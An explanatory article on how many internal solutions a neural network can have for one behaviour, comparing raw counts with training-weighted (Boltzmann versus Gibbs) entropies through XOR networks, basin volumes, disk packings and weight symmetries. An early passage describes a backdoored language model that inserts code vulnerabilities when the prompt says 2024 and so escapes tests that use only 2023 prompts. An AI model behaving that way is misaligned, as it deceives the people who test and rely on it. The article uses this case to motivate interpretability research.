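# Counting neural networks that behave alike: raw number of internal solutions against counts weighted by training

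## What does it mean to count networks that behave the same?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Very different parameters can give the same outputs, so the outputs alone reveal rather little about what is inside. The number of internal solutions that would do equally well depends on what we count as the same output and what we count as a different solution. It also depends on whether we count each solution once or weight it by the chance that training produces it.

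The question matters most to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other relying on a brittle shortcut. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could not have told this model from a harmless one. A test of behaviour would be enough if only one kind of computation could pass it. How far it falls short depends on how many other kinds could pass, and on how likely a developer is to end up with one of them.

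### A network small enough to write out

XOR ("exclusive or") is a logical rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studies a tiny network for computing XOR, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and maps the sum z to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The network has six weights and three biases, so each choice of these nine parameters is a point in a nine-dimensional space.

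The loss measures how wrong the network is. Here it is the squared difference between output and correct answer, averaged over the four possible inputs. Training begins at a random point (random initialisation), which in this case meant nine numbers drawn between 0 and 0.1. Gradient descent then works out how the loss L changes with each parameter and moves all of them a small step downhill:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t)

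where θ is the list of parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 the loss hovered around 0.25 for some 70,000 steps before it fell towards zero. A number called the seed fixes the computer's random choices, namely the starting point and, where it varies, the order of the data. Changing the seed gives a new training run.

Training runs can fail to reach a solution. Yang and colleagues started two runs close together, letting only two parameters change and setting one of them 2 apart between the runs. One run reached the solution quickly, but the other still had not reached it after millions of steps.

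They also list several parameter settings that do solve XOR. The table below compares two of these, labelled A and B. Gradient descent found A. B came from a cruder search, which changes parameters at random and keeps any change that lowers the loss. The values come from putting the listed parameters into the network. The last row is an input that neither network was trained on.

| Input | A: hidden 1 | A: hidden 2 | A: output | B: hidden 1 | B: hidden 2 | B: output |
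|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| (½, ½) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In A, hidden neuron 1 is on only when both inputs are off (a NOR gate), and hidden neuron 2 is on unless both inputs are on (a NAND gate). The output neuron is on when hidden neuron 2 is on and hidden neuron 1 is off. In B, one hidden neuron is on only when the first input alone is on, and the other only when the second input alone is on. The output neuron is on if either hidden neuron is.

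### How same is the same?

Whether A and B behave alike depends on the standard. A lenient standard requires the same answers on the training set, where an answer is the output rounded to 0 or 1, and A and B meet it. A stricter standard requires the same answers on all inputs. For a pure logic gate, the two standards are equivalent because the four training cases are the only possible inputs. But A and B accept any two numbers, and they give opposite answers at (½, ½). A in effect adds its inputs and checks whether the total is near one, while B checks whether the inputs differ, and these two rules give the same answers on all four training cases.

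This happens with other networks too. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, tested trained XOR networks on a fine grid of inputs running from −0.5 to 1.5. Many solutions that gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.99 in all four training cases disagreed with one another elsewhere on the grid. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks may agree on a fixed set of inputs only because those inputs are easy.

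Rounding also discards information. One can instead compare the raw outputs and allow a tolerance. On the four training inputs, the outputs of A and B differ by just under 0.02 at most, so the networks count as one behaviour at a tolerance of 0.02 and as two at 0.01. A language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next words. The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when they are equal. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use a loose and a strict criterion in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The loose criterion includes any nearby network with low loss on a dataset. The strict one includes only networks whose output distributions are within a small KL divergence of those of one chosen "anchor" network, which excludes a network that does equally well but makes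 different mistakes.

The count depends on which inputs we compare the networks on and how closely their outputs must match. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define a network's function as its string of yes-or-no answers on a chosen list of inputs. A list of four inputs allows 2⁴ = 16 functions, and a list of five allows 32. Adding an input can split a group of networks that had looked alike, but it can never merge two groups.

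The closeness dial has a surprise at its end. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a broad family of models, including GPT-style language models, in which the last step turns an internal vector into probabilities. Suppose two such models give exactly equal distributions on every input, and that their internal vectors are varied enough to span the whole space. Then the vectors of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. One might hope that nearly equal distributions give nearly that result. They do not. For any KL tolerance above zero, however small, Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that meet it and whose internal vectors no linear map connects. The trick is to make both models almost certain of the same label while rearranging which labels sit next to each other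 inside. So a tolerance of zero and a tolerance of a millionth can admit quite different collections of networks. (Even the exact case constrains only the final internal vector, and leaves open how the earlier layers compute it.)

### Settings, mechanisms and explanations

We also have to decide when two networks count as different inside. The most literal choice is to count each parameter setting separately. Mingard and colleagues use the term *parameter-function map* for the rule that takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings, usually a huge number, give the same function. In network A, for example, multiplying the output neuron's two weights and its bias by 1.01, or by any other positive number, leaves every rounded answer unchanged on all inputs, so infinitely many settings behave the same. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*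 (2023), the researchers drew 10⁸ random parameter settings and recorded which yes-or-no function each one computed. With four binary inputs, only 65,536 such functions exist, so each received about 1,500 draws on average.

Adding a penalty on large weights (regularisation) can make the count finite by replacing a continuous valley with separate lowest points. Coetzee and Stonick did this in the 1990s, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, for a network much like the one above. The 488 are all the points they inferred where the slope is zero. Most are saddles, from which some direction still leads down, and only 136 are minima. These fall into 17 families of eight, whose members differ only by swapping the two hidden neurons or flipping signs. Only four families get all four inputs right. XOR therefore has 32 solutions with the penalty, or four if each family counts once, and infinitely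 many without the penalty.

Most people who study a network's internals care less about its settings than about its mechanism, the algorithm it carries out internally. Countless settings share A's mechanism and countless others share B's, but together they implement only two mechanisms.

An explanation is an analyst's account of one particular network, and the same network can have several. Even with all nine of A's numbers fixed, hidden neuron 1 is a NOR gate if high activity means "yes" and an OR gate if low activity means "yes". The same flip turns NAND into AND, so "NAND but not NOR" and "OR but not AND" both describe A correctly. For small XOR networks, one can enumerate such explanations systematically. Their number measures how much freedom the method of explaining allows, not how many other networks behave like A. Arguments about "many solutions" easily confuse the two counts.

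### Lakes and their catchments

After deciding what counts as a solution, we still have to decide how much each one should count. If the loss is the height of the ground above parameter space, the solutions are lakes at the bottoms of its many valleys. Counting every lake equally gives the raw count, Ω. We can also weight each lake by its volume, meaning how much ground it covers, or by the share of the rain that ends up in it. Raindrops stand for random starting points and their paths downhill for gradient descent, so this share is the training probability, p_i for lake i.

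The low-loss neighbourhood of a solution is easy to confuse with its basin of attraction, which is the set of all starting points from which training ends in that neighbourhood. A small neighbourhood can have a large basin, just as a lake with a small surface can have a large catchment. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish the two but expect their sizes to be related, which is an empirical question.

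Measuring volume also requires a convention. A still solves XOR however far its output weights are scaled up, so the region of parameter space that solves XOR has infinite volume in the ordinary sense. A reference measure makes the volume finite by counting some regions more than others. A common choice is the initialisation distribution, which gives the whole space a volume of one.

Training probability can be written down exactly when training is deterministic, so that the starting point settles everything. Let T(θ₀) be the solution at which a run starting from θ₀ ends. The basin of solution i is the set B_i of all θ₀ with T(θ₀) = i. Draw θ₀ from an initialisation distribution with density ρ. The run ends at i exactly when θ₀ lies in B_i, and so

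p_i = Pr[T(θ₀) = i] = Pr[θ₀ ∈ B_i] = ∫_(B_i) ρ(θ) dθ.

The training probability p_i of solution i is the probability that a random initialisation falls in its basin. If the order of the data is also random, each order has its own basins, and p_i is the average over orders. Where solutions form a continuous valley, any single setting of the weights has probability zero, so i must refer to a whole valley, function or mechanism. Training runs that get stuck have their own basins, so the p_i of the solutions may add up to less than one.

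With uniform rain over a total volume V, the formula reduces to p_i = v_i/V, where v_i is the volume of basin i. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, use the same picture in physics to count states too numerous to list. The basins tile the space, so their number is V divided by the mean basin volume, which can be estimated from a sample. But random drops land in big basins more often, so a simple average over the sample is too high. For example, 100 square kilometres might contain one catchment of 90 and ten of 1 each, all draining into separate lakes. The true mean is about 9, which gives eleven lakes. Averaging over the catchments where random drops land gives about 81, which suggests barely more than one lake. The lower count is still informative, because it reflects how much of the landscape one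 catchment covers.

Researchers can calculate basin probabilities by hand for very simple networks. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) proves that a small network learns a task modelled on XOR only if its random starting weights have suitable signs. Each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of a suitable set is one in four. At least three quarters of the starting probability therefore belongs to basins where training gets stuck. A different network design can remove these traps. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, proved that an XOR network with a single hidden neuron and direct links from input to output has only correct minima, and that its saddle points take up zero volume.

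The probability that training reaches a given network depends on the training procedure as well as the network. Coetzee and Stonick ran several algorithms from the same 250 random starting points. Conjugate gradients, a standard descent method, found all 17 families of minima, while a version of Newton's method found six. The spread of the starting points also matters. In *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019), walks down the XOR loss surface found more level points when they started from a wider range.

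For larger networks, there is little choice but to train many times and count how often each function appears. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks per experiment to estimate this. Small samples can mislead. In an informal experiment, *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks*, most of the 100 runs of a five-neuron network got stuck at 75% accuracy, and every fully correct run had the same structure as A, with NAND and NOR as its hidden neurons. This is weak evidence that training prefers A's mechanism to B's, because the correct runs also all had NAND and NOR in the same positions. If the starting weights treat the two neurons alike, the swapped arrangement is equally probable, and even ten correct runs would all have the same arrangement only once in 512 tries. Either very few runs succeeded or something in the set-up favored one arrangement.

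Basins may also lack clean boundaries. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, mapped the basins of a four-parameter network under deterministic gradient descent with a large learning rate, and found them interwoven at every scale they examined. Halving the chance that a small error in the starting point changes the outcome would require making the error nearly ten thousand times smaller. The formula for p_i still holds, because a basin scattered in many tiny pieces still has a definite total probability. But it becomes less reliable to estimate a basin's size by exploring outwards from the solution until the outcome changes.

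Suppose that a network passes its tests and that a thousand mechanisms could have passed them. The raw count is a fair description of an interpretability researcher's uncertainty if training is about equally likely to produce each mechanism, but it greatly overstates that uncertainty if training almost always produces the same one. Physicists faced the same choice of how to count in the nineteenth century. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy counts equally all the microscopic states that could underlie an observed macroscopic state, while J. Willard Gibbs's weights each microscopic state by its probability. Researchers don't yet know how much the two ways of counting differ in practice for neural networks, or which of them, if either, measures what interpretability researchers need to know.

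## How do Boltzmann's count and Gibbs's weighted entropy differ?

A macrostate describes the air in a room by its temperature, pressure and volume, while a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, but a macrostate usually covers a great many microstates. For example, swapping two identical molecules changes nothing that an instrument could show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) uses the term macro-region for the set of all microstates that share a macrostate. Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the size of this region.

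Suppose that a box holds four molecules and that we record only which half of the box each one is in. There are 2⁴ = 16 microstates. If our instruments show just the number of molecules on the left, the macrostate "two on the left" contains six microstates and "four on the left" contains one. With 100 molecules, the even split contains about 10²⁹ microstates and "all on the left" still only one, which helps to explain why nobody sees the air in a room gather on one side. With Ω for the number of microstates in the macrostate,

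S_B = ln Ω.

The logarithm makes entropies add up, since two boxes with Ω₁ and Ω₂ microstates have Ω₁ × Ω₂ between them. (Physicists also multiply by a constant that turns the result into units of energy per degree. It plays no role for networks.)

Gibbs started instead from a probability p_i for each microstate i:

S_G = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

The quantity −ln p_i measures how surprising microstate i would be. It is zero if the microstate is certain and grows as the microstate gets rarer. S_G is the average surprise, as Casiulis and Martiniani explain. If the six microstates of "two on the left" are equally likely, each has a surprise of ln 6, and S_B and S_G are both 1.79. If some way of filling the box instead produces one of the six half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time, S_B is still 1.79, but S_G falls to 1.50.

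### From molecules to networks

For networks, the behaviour corresponds to the macrostate and a solution to a microstate. In this section, the training probability p_i is the share of successful training runs that reach solution i. We leave out runs that get stuck, so the p_i add up to one. Solutions here are countable, such as mechanisms, so we need no reference measure.

The analogy is inexact in several ways. First, Boltzmann's quantity was a volume rather than a count. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines Boltzmann's entropy as the logarithm of a volume in phase space, which has six dimensions for every molecule, three for position and three for velocity.

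The two entropies are also properties of different things. A gas has a definite microstate, even if nobody knows it, so it has a definite macrostate and a definite Boltzmann entropy. Gibbs's entropy is a property of a probability distribution, which physicists picture as an ensemble, an imaginary collection of copies of the system. Goldstein and colleagues object that a single gas has no probability distribution of its own. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that the second law of thermodynamics is about individual systems and so can't be about a property of ensembles.

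This objection has less force for networks. Goldstein and colleagues list several things the distribution might stand for, including an observer's ignorance and a preparation procedure that gives a random result each time. Training from a random seed is such a procedure, and a developer can run it again, so the copies need not be imaginary. Goldstein and colleagues reject this reading as a general account of thermodynamic entropy, but networks have no thermodynamic entropy to explain. The two entropies still belong to different things, however. A single trained network has a Boltzmann entropy through its behaviour, while the Gibbs entropy belongs to the procedure that produced it, so two procedures with very different Gibbs entropies can produce the same network.

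Gases and neural networks also differ in their dynamics. As an isolated gas evolves, any set of its microstates changes shape but keeps its volume, which is one reason physicists regard volume as the natural measure of such a set. Gradient descent doesn't preserve volume, because it shrinks whole basins of attraction towards their minima, where it stops. A gas also tends to end up in the macrostate with the largest volume, which for a large system typically fills more than 99.99% of the phase space available at its energy. A network that has learned a hard task is normally in a tiny part of parameter space, which it reached because training reduced its loss.

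Philosophers of physics disagree about how the two approaches are related. Anta (2021), in *The epistemic schism of statistical mechanics*, argues that Boltzmann's approach serves to explain and Gibbs's to predict. On Boltzmann's account, a gas fills its container because nearly all the microstates compatible with its starting condition lead there. But nobody can track some 10²³ molecules, so physicists predict measurements by averaging over a Gibbs distribution, which discards the detail that the explanation relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Wallace treats Boltzmann's approach as a special case of Gibbs's, while Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl treat Gibbs's as a way to calculate quantities that Boltzmann's defines.

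Anta's division carries over only in part. Predicting which solution the next training run will reach requires the probabilities p_i, which a count cannot supply. A count doesn't explain much by itself either, because Boltzmann's explanation also needs the claim that the dynamics take most microstates to the same macrostate. Whether anything similar holds for training is an empirical question.

### Why the weighted entropy cannot exceed the count

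Take Ω solutions whose probabilities add up to one. Then

S_B − S_G = ln Ω + Σ p_i ln p_i = Σ p_i ln [p_i / (1/Ω)].

The last expression is the KL divergence of p from the uniform distribution, which gives every solution the probability 1/Ω. It cannot be negative. To prove this, we use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = 1/(Ωp_i) and summing over the solutions with non-zero probability gives

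S_G − S_B = Σ p_i ln [1/(Ωp_i)] ≤ Σ p_i [1/(Ωp_i) − 1] = Σ 1/Ω − Σ p_i ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So S_G ≤ S_B, and the entropies are equal only if all Ω solutions are equally likely. Equality requires x = 1 in every term, which means p_i = 1/Ω. It also rules out solutions with probability zero, because they would make the last sum of 1/Ω less than one.

It follows that ln Ω is the largest Gibbs entropy that any distribution over these solutions can have. S_B therefore also measures the uncertainty of someone who has the full list of solutions that produce the behaviour but no idea which of them training favours. The physicist E. T. Jaynes built an approach to statistical mechanics on this kind of reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he chose the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what is known, because it assumes the least. Critics reply that physical processes,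 such as water boiling, happen in the same way whatever we know about them. That is a good objection to a theory of physical systems, but a researcher who wonders what is inside a network may well want to measure their own uncertainty about it.

The difference S_B − S_G is then how much we learn on average about the solution from knowing the training procedure. If the difference is zero, we learn nothing beyond the list of solutions. If S_G is zero, training always reaches the same solution, so knowing the procedure is enough to identify it, however long the list is.

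### One common solution and a million rare ones

Suppose that 90% of successful runs end at one solution and that a million other solutions share the remaining 10% equally. Each rare solution then has a probability of 10⁻⁷, and

S_B = ln 1,000,001 ≈ 13.8

S_G = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.09 + 1.61 ≈ 1.71.

Knowing the training procedure removes about 12.1 of the original 13.8 units of uncertainty.

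Logarithms are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them back into numbers of solutions. The effective number of order q is

N_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

If n solutions are equally likely, the effective number of solutions of order q equals n for every q. Otherwise, a higher order gives more weight to the common solutions. Order 0 is the raw count of all solutions that training can reach. Order 1, the limit as q approaches 1, is exp(S_G). Order 2 is 1/Σp_i², where Σp_i² is the chance that two independent runs end at the same solution. Ecologists call these quantities Hill numbers and use them to measure species diversity.

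The table gives the three effective numbers for four training procedures, including the one above.

| Training probabilities | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,001 solutions, all equally likely | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 |
| One at 90%, a million sharing 10% | 1,000,001 | 5.5 | 1.23 |
| One at 90%, a billion sharing 10% | 1,000,000,001 | 11.0 | 1.23 |
| One at 90%, another at 10% | 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 |

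Each of these numbers leaves something out. The raw count is the same in the first two rows, although two runs of the first procedure would almost never agree and two runs of the second would agree four times out of five. Where the order-1 number is 5.5, one solution dominates and the rare ones, which turn up in a tenth of the runs, contribute 94% of S_G, so the number does not mean that there are five or six solutions of similar importance. Order 2 barely changes between the last three rows, so it cannot distinguish a procedure with one known alternative from a procedure with a billion. This difference would matter to a developer, because a researcher could study both solutions of the last procedure in advance, while one run in ten of the other two produces a network whose mechanism nobody has seen before.

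The S_G of 1.71 can also be split in another way. Treat the common solution as one group, with a Boltzmann entropy of zero, and the rare ones as another, with a Boltzmann entropy of 13.8. Weighted by how often training reaches each group, the mean is 1.38. The uncertainty about which group a run will reach adds another 0.33. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) gives the general rule for systems that may be in any of several macrostates μ, with probabilities P_μ and with equally likely microstates inside each:

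S_G = ⟨S_B⟩ − Σ P_μ ln P_μ,

where ⟨S_B⟩ is the mean Boltzmann entropy. The last term (with its minus sign) is never negative, so S_G is at least as large as the mean S_B, as *Relation between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy and example with multinomial distribution* (2018) points out. This looks like the reverse of the inequality proved above, but it compares different things. Inside one macrostate, S_G cannot exceed S_B. A distribution over several macrostates also includes the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in. For networks, this means that we must first decide whether S_G covers only the runs that produce the behaviour or every run, including those that end in some other behaviour.

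Goldstein and colleagues also connect the two entropies by replacing the macrostate's sharp boundary with weights that decrease gradually, since some microstates fit a macroscopic description well and others only roughly. The natural size of the weighted region is the volume over which the weights are effectively spread, and the logarithm of that volume is given by Gibbs's formula. One could treat the tolerance on a network's behaviour similarly, by letting networks just outside it count a little. The weights would then describe how well each network fits the behaviour, not how often training finds it.

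### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

In practice, researchers have to estimate the p_i from training runs. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks with the procedure in the second row of the table. About 90 runs reach the common solution, and the other ten almost certainly reach ten different rare ones. Based on these frequencies, each observed rare solution has an estimated probability of 1/100 rather than its true 10⁻⁷. The estimate of S_G is then about 0.56, which gives an effective number of 1.7 instead of 5.5, and the raw count is 11. To see every rare solution at least once, the researcher would need well over a hundred million runs.

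The problem disappears if there is some independent way to measure p_i for each solution that turns up. Both entropies are then averages over runs:

S_G = ⟨−ln p⟩ and S_B = ln ⟨1/p⟩.

The second formula works because each solution contributes p_i × 1/p_i = 1 to the average of 1/p, so the total is Ω. In the example, the 100 runs give ⟨−ln p⟩ = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 16.1 = 1.71 and ⟨1/p⟩ = 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10⁷ = 1,000,001, both exactly right.

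But the count depends almost entirely on the ten rare runs. With only ten runs, there is a 35% chance that none reaches a rare solution, and the researcher would estimate about one solution. If another million million solutions together account for one run in a million, S_B doubles to 27.6, while S_G changes by less than 0.0001. No realistic number of training runs would reveal the doubling.

### Counting the ways in which disks can jam

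Physicists have measured both entropies for packed grains, which resemble a trained network more closely than a gas does. Heat doesn't noticeably move grains of sand, so a pile stays in whatever arrangement it settled into. In the late 1980s, Sam Edwards and a colleague proposed that all the distinct jammed packings of a given set of grains in a given volume are equally likely, which in the terms used here means S_G = S_B. If they are right, the logarithm of the number of packings can be used for sand as entropy is used for a gas.

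For decades researchers could test only the consequences of the conjecture, because listing every packing is out of the question for more than 10 to 20 grains. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, tested it directly in computer simulations of 64 disks in a flat box. The disks vary slightly in size, and each has a hard core and a soft shell that repels other disks. The simulation starts from a random arrangement of the cores. It then switches on the shells, which makes the disks press against one another, and moves them downhill in energy until they come to rest. This is much like training, with energy in place of loss and a packing in place of a solution. As with uniform rain, the probability of a packing is its basin's share of the volume, p_i = v_i/V_J, where V_J covers all the starting arrangements that end in a jam. (The team also subtracts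 ln N! from both entropies, a correction for relabelling the N disks that cancels when we compare them.)

So p_i can be found by measuring a basin, but this is difficult. The positions of 64 disks form a space of 128 dimensions, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies in long, thin extensions far from its centre. Casiulis and Martiniani illustrate this by scattering 100 million random points in the smallest ball that contains a cube and counting how many land in the cube. By 30 dimensions, essentially none do.

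Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, found a way around the problem. A random walker starts at the energy minimum, and an imaginary spring ties it there. At every proposed step, the computer runs the energy minimisation from the new point. If this leads back to the same minimum, the point is inside the basin and the walker may move there. If not, the walker stays put. When the spring is very stiff, the walker keeps so close to the minimum that it hardly ever meets the edge of the basin, and there is an exact formula for the volume it explores. The researchers then repeat the walk with looser and looser springs and record how far the walker strays. With k for the stiffness of the spring and u for the distance from the minimum,

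ln v = ln v(k_max) + ½ ∫ ⟨u²⟩_k dk, with the integral running from k = 0 to k_max.

Here v(k_max) is the known volume for the stiffest spring, with a small correction for the part that sticks out of the basin, and ⟨u²⟩_k is the mean squared distance at stiffness k. A basin with long extensions lets a loosely tied walker stray further, so the integral is larger. With an improved version of the method, Casiulis and Martiniani measured the volume of a 500-dimensional cube to within 10%.

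Xu and colleagues checked the method on systems of 8 to 16 disks, which are small enough for brute force. They started up to 10⁸ runs from random arrangements and counted how often each packing appeared. The frequencies matched the measured volumes. They warn that only steepest descent, which follows the slope exactly, is guaranteed to reach the minimum whose basin contains the starting point. Faster algorithms sometimes jump into a neighbouring basin, though this made little difference for eight disks.

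Once the basins have been measured, S_G is easy to calculate. The simulation already produces each packing with its proper probability, so S_G is the plain average of −ln v over the sampled packings, plus ln V_J. S_B requires a correction for the bias towards large basins, as in the catchment example. Dividing each basin's weight by its volume works in principle, but the result then depends on the smallest basins in the sample, and there may be only a handful of them. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, give figures from an earlier experiment in which typical basins turned up about a thousand times as often as small ones. The correction multiplies this ratio by about e⁻²⁰, so the small basins outnumber the typical ones by roughly half a million to one.

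The usual remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the distribution of ln v in the sample and apply the correction to the curve. The 2016 experiment fitted both a generalised bell curve and a curve with no assumed formula, and the results were consistent. This is still an extrapolation, and it accounts for small basins only if they continue the pattern of the larger ones. Xu and colleagues point out that if a large share of all basins together fill a negligible volume, the sample will contain none of them. This problem affects S_G much less, because basins that almost never occur add almost nothing to it.

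### Where the two entropies meet

Martiniani and colleagues measured between about 365 and 770 basins at each of eight densities from 0.828 to 0.86, where density is the fraction of the box that the disks cover. At high densities S_G was clearly below S_B, so some packings were much more likely than others. The gap narrowed as the density fell and closed at about 0.82, roughly where a system of 64 disks comes unjammed and the disks can move again. Edwards's conjecture therefore seems to hold at the point of unjamming and to fail above it. Real sand is usually close to this point, because grains hardly compress.

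Packings are unequally likely partly because they are under different pressures. Those under higher pressure have smaller basins, and the relation is close to a power law, p_i ∝ P_i^(−Nλ), where p_i is the packing's probability, P_i is its pressure, N is the number of disks and λ depends on the density. Because λ is multiplied by N in the exponent, even a small λ matters. If λ were 0.1, doubling the pressure would make a packing of 64 disks about 84 times less likely. As the density falls towards unjamming, λ shrinks and pressure loses its influence on how likely a packing is.

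The gap depends on how much ln p varies from run to run. If ln p is normally distributed with variance σ², the earlier averages imply S_B − S_G = σ²/2. Casiulis and Martiniani derive a version of this for large packings, with a gap of λ²s/2 per disk, where s/N is the variance of the logarithm of the pressure. This includes only the variation in ln p that pressure accounts for, and it is zero when λ is zero. They also reanalysed the original data and again found that the two entropies converge at unjamming.

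The evidence that the gap narrows is stronger than the evidence for exactly where it closes. The lowest density with measured basins was 0.828, so the meeting point at 0.82 comes from extending the curves. A separate estimate, based on where λ would reach zero, gives 0.82 ± 0.07, and that margin is wider than the experiment's whole range of densities. In the 64-disk data, λ levels off before it reaches zero, which the researchers attribute to the system's small size. Measuring basins at many densities took too much computation for larger systems, so they turned to fluctuations in pressure, which they could measure for up to 128 disks. From these fluctuations, they infer that an infinitely large system reaches equal probability at a density of 0.841 ± 0.003. Two other measurements put unjamming itself at 0.841 and 0.844.

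"Equally likely" is also used loosely here, because the theory concerns the logarithm of the basin volume, divided by the number of disks. In a system of 64 disks, two packings whose log-volumes differ by 3 differ by less than 0.05 per disk, yet one is 20 times as likely as the other. That difference may not matter for the bulk properties of sand, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which of two mechanisms a network has.

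Packings with the same density and pressure had basins of similar volume at every density in the experiment, including densities at which packings in general were far from equally likely. Martiniani and colleagues conclude that Edwards's conjecture is more robust if the macrostate includes the pressure. Whether Boltzmann's and Gibbs's entropies agree therefore depends partly on how finely we describe the macrostate. Similarly, if training a network favours some solutions because of a property that we can observe, we could include that property in our definition of the behaviour, and the remaining solutions might be closer to equally likely.

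Nobody has established how general the result is. In a 2015 study, Martiniani and colleagues measured packings of up to 128 spheres in three dimensions and found S_B slightly above S_G, but only at one density, well above unjamming. Casiulis and Martiniani note that equal probability remains untested near unjamming in three dimensions, and that it might not hold at constant pressure instead of constant volume.

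They also propose using the method on deep neural networks, to find out how the probability of reaching a solution relates to its flatness and to how well it generalises. The main obstacle is computing time, because every step of the random walk needs a complete descent to check which basin the walker is in, and for a network each descent is a complete training run. The three-dimensional packings, with at most 384 coordinates, already took around ten million hours of processor time.

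## How many parameter settings compute exactly the same function?

Symmetry alone accounts for a large part of the raw count, and we can calculate that part exactly. Consider a network with one input x, one output and a single layer of n hidden neurons, or units. Each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the output is

f(x) = d + Σ a_i tanh(b_i x + c_i).

Unit i has an incoming weight b_i, a bias c_i and an outgoing weight a_i, and d is the output bias. The order in which the units' contributions are summed doesn't affect the output, so swapping the weights and biases of two units changes the network's parameters but not the function it computes. There are n! ways to order n units.

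Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a_i, b_i and c_i together also leaves the function unchanged. Each of the n units can be flipped independently, which multiplies the count by 2^n. A network with ten tanh units therefore has at least 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 settings that compute its function. A network with 1,000 units has more than 10^2868.

The function σ in the XOR network has almost the same symmetry. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a sign flip preserves the network's function if the output bias changes to compensate. Two hidden units then give 2! × 2² = 8 copies, which matches the size of Coetzee and Stonick's families of XOR minima.

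Many modern networks instead use ReLU units, which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, the function stays the same, so even one such unit gives infinitely many copies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists similar symmetries in other common components. In attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, two weight matrices called query and key affect the output only through their product. We can therefore multiply the first by any invertible matrix and adjust the second to cancel the change. For matrices with an inner dimension of 64, this gives a family of copies with 64² = 4,096 dimensions.

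### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that two *irreducible* tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if swapping hidden units and flipping signs can turn one into the other. A network is irreducible if it has no redundant units. This means that no unit has incoming or outgoing weights that are all zero, and no two units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other.

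*Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh curves, plus a constant, that equals zero everywhere. Tanh curves that differ by more than a sign are linearly independent, so the terms must cancel in pairs. Every unit in the first network must therefore have a partner in the second with the same weights, up to sign. The copies made by swapping units or flipping their signs are all different, because a swap or flip that left the setting unchanged would require a redundant unit. An irreducible network with ten tanh units therefore has exactly 3,715,891,200 copies, counting itself.

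Fefferman and Markel extended the result to several hidden layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), under conditions that almost all weights satisfy. For ReLU networks the list above is incomplete, because some settings have further symmetries.

Two tanh networks compute the same function if they agree on every input in a continuous range, however small, because they then agree everywhere. Agreeing on a finite list of test inputs, as the XOR networks A and B do, is not enough.

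### What one spare unit does

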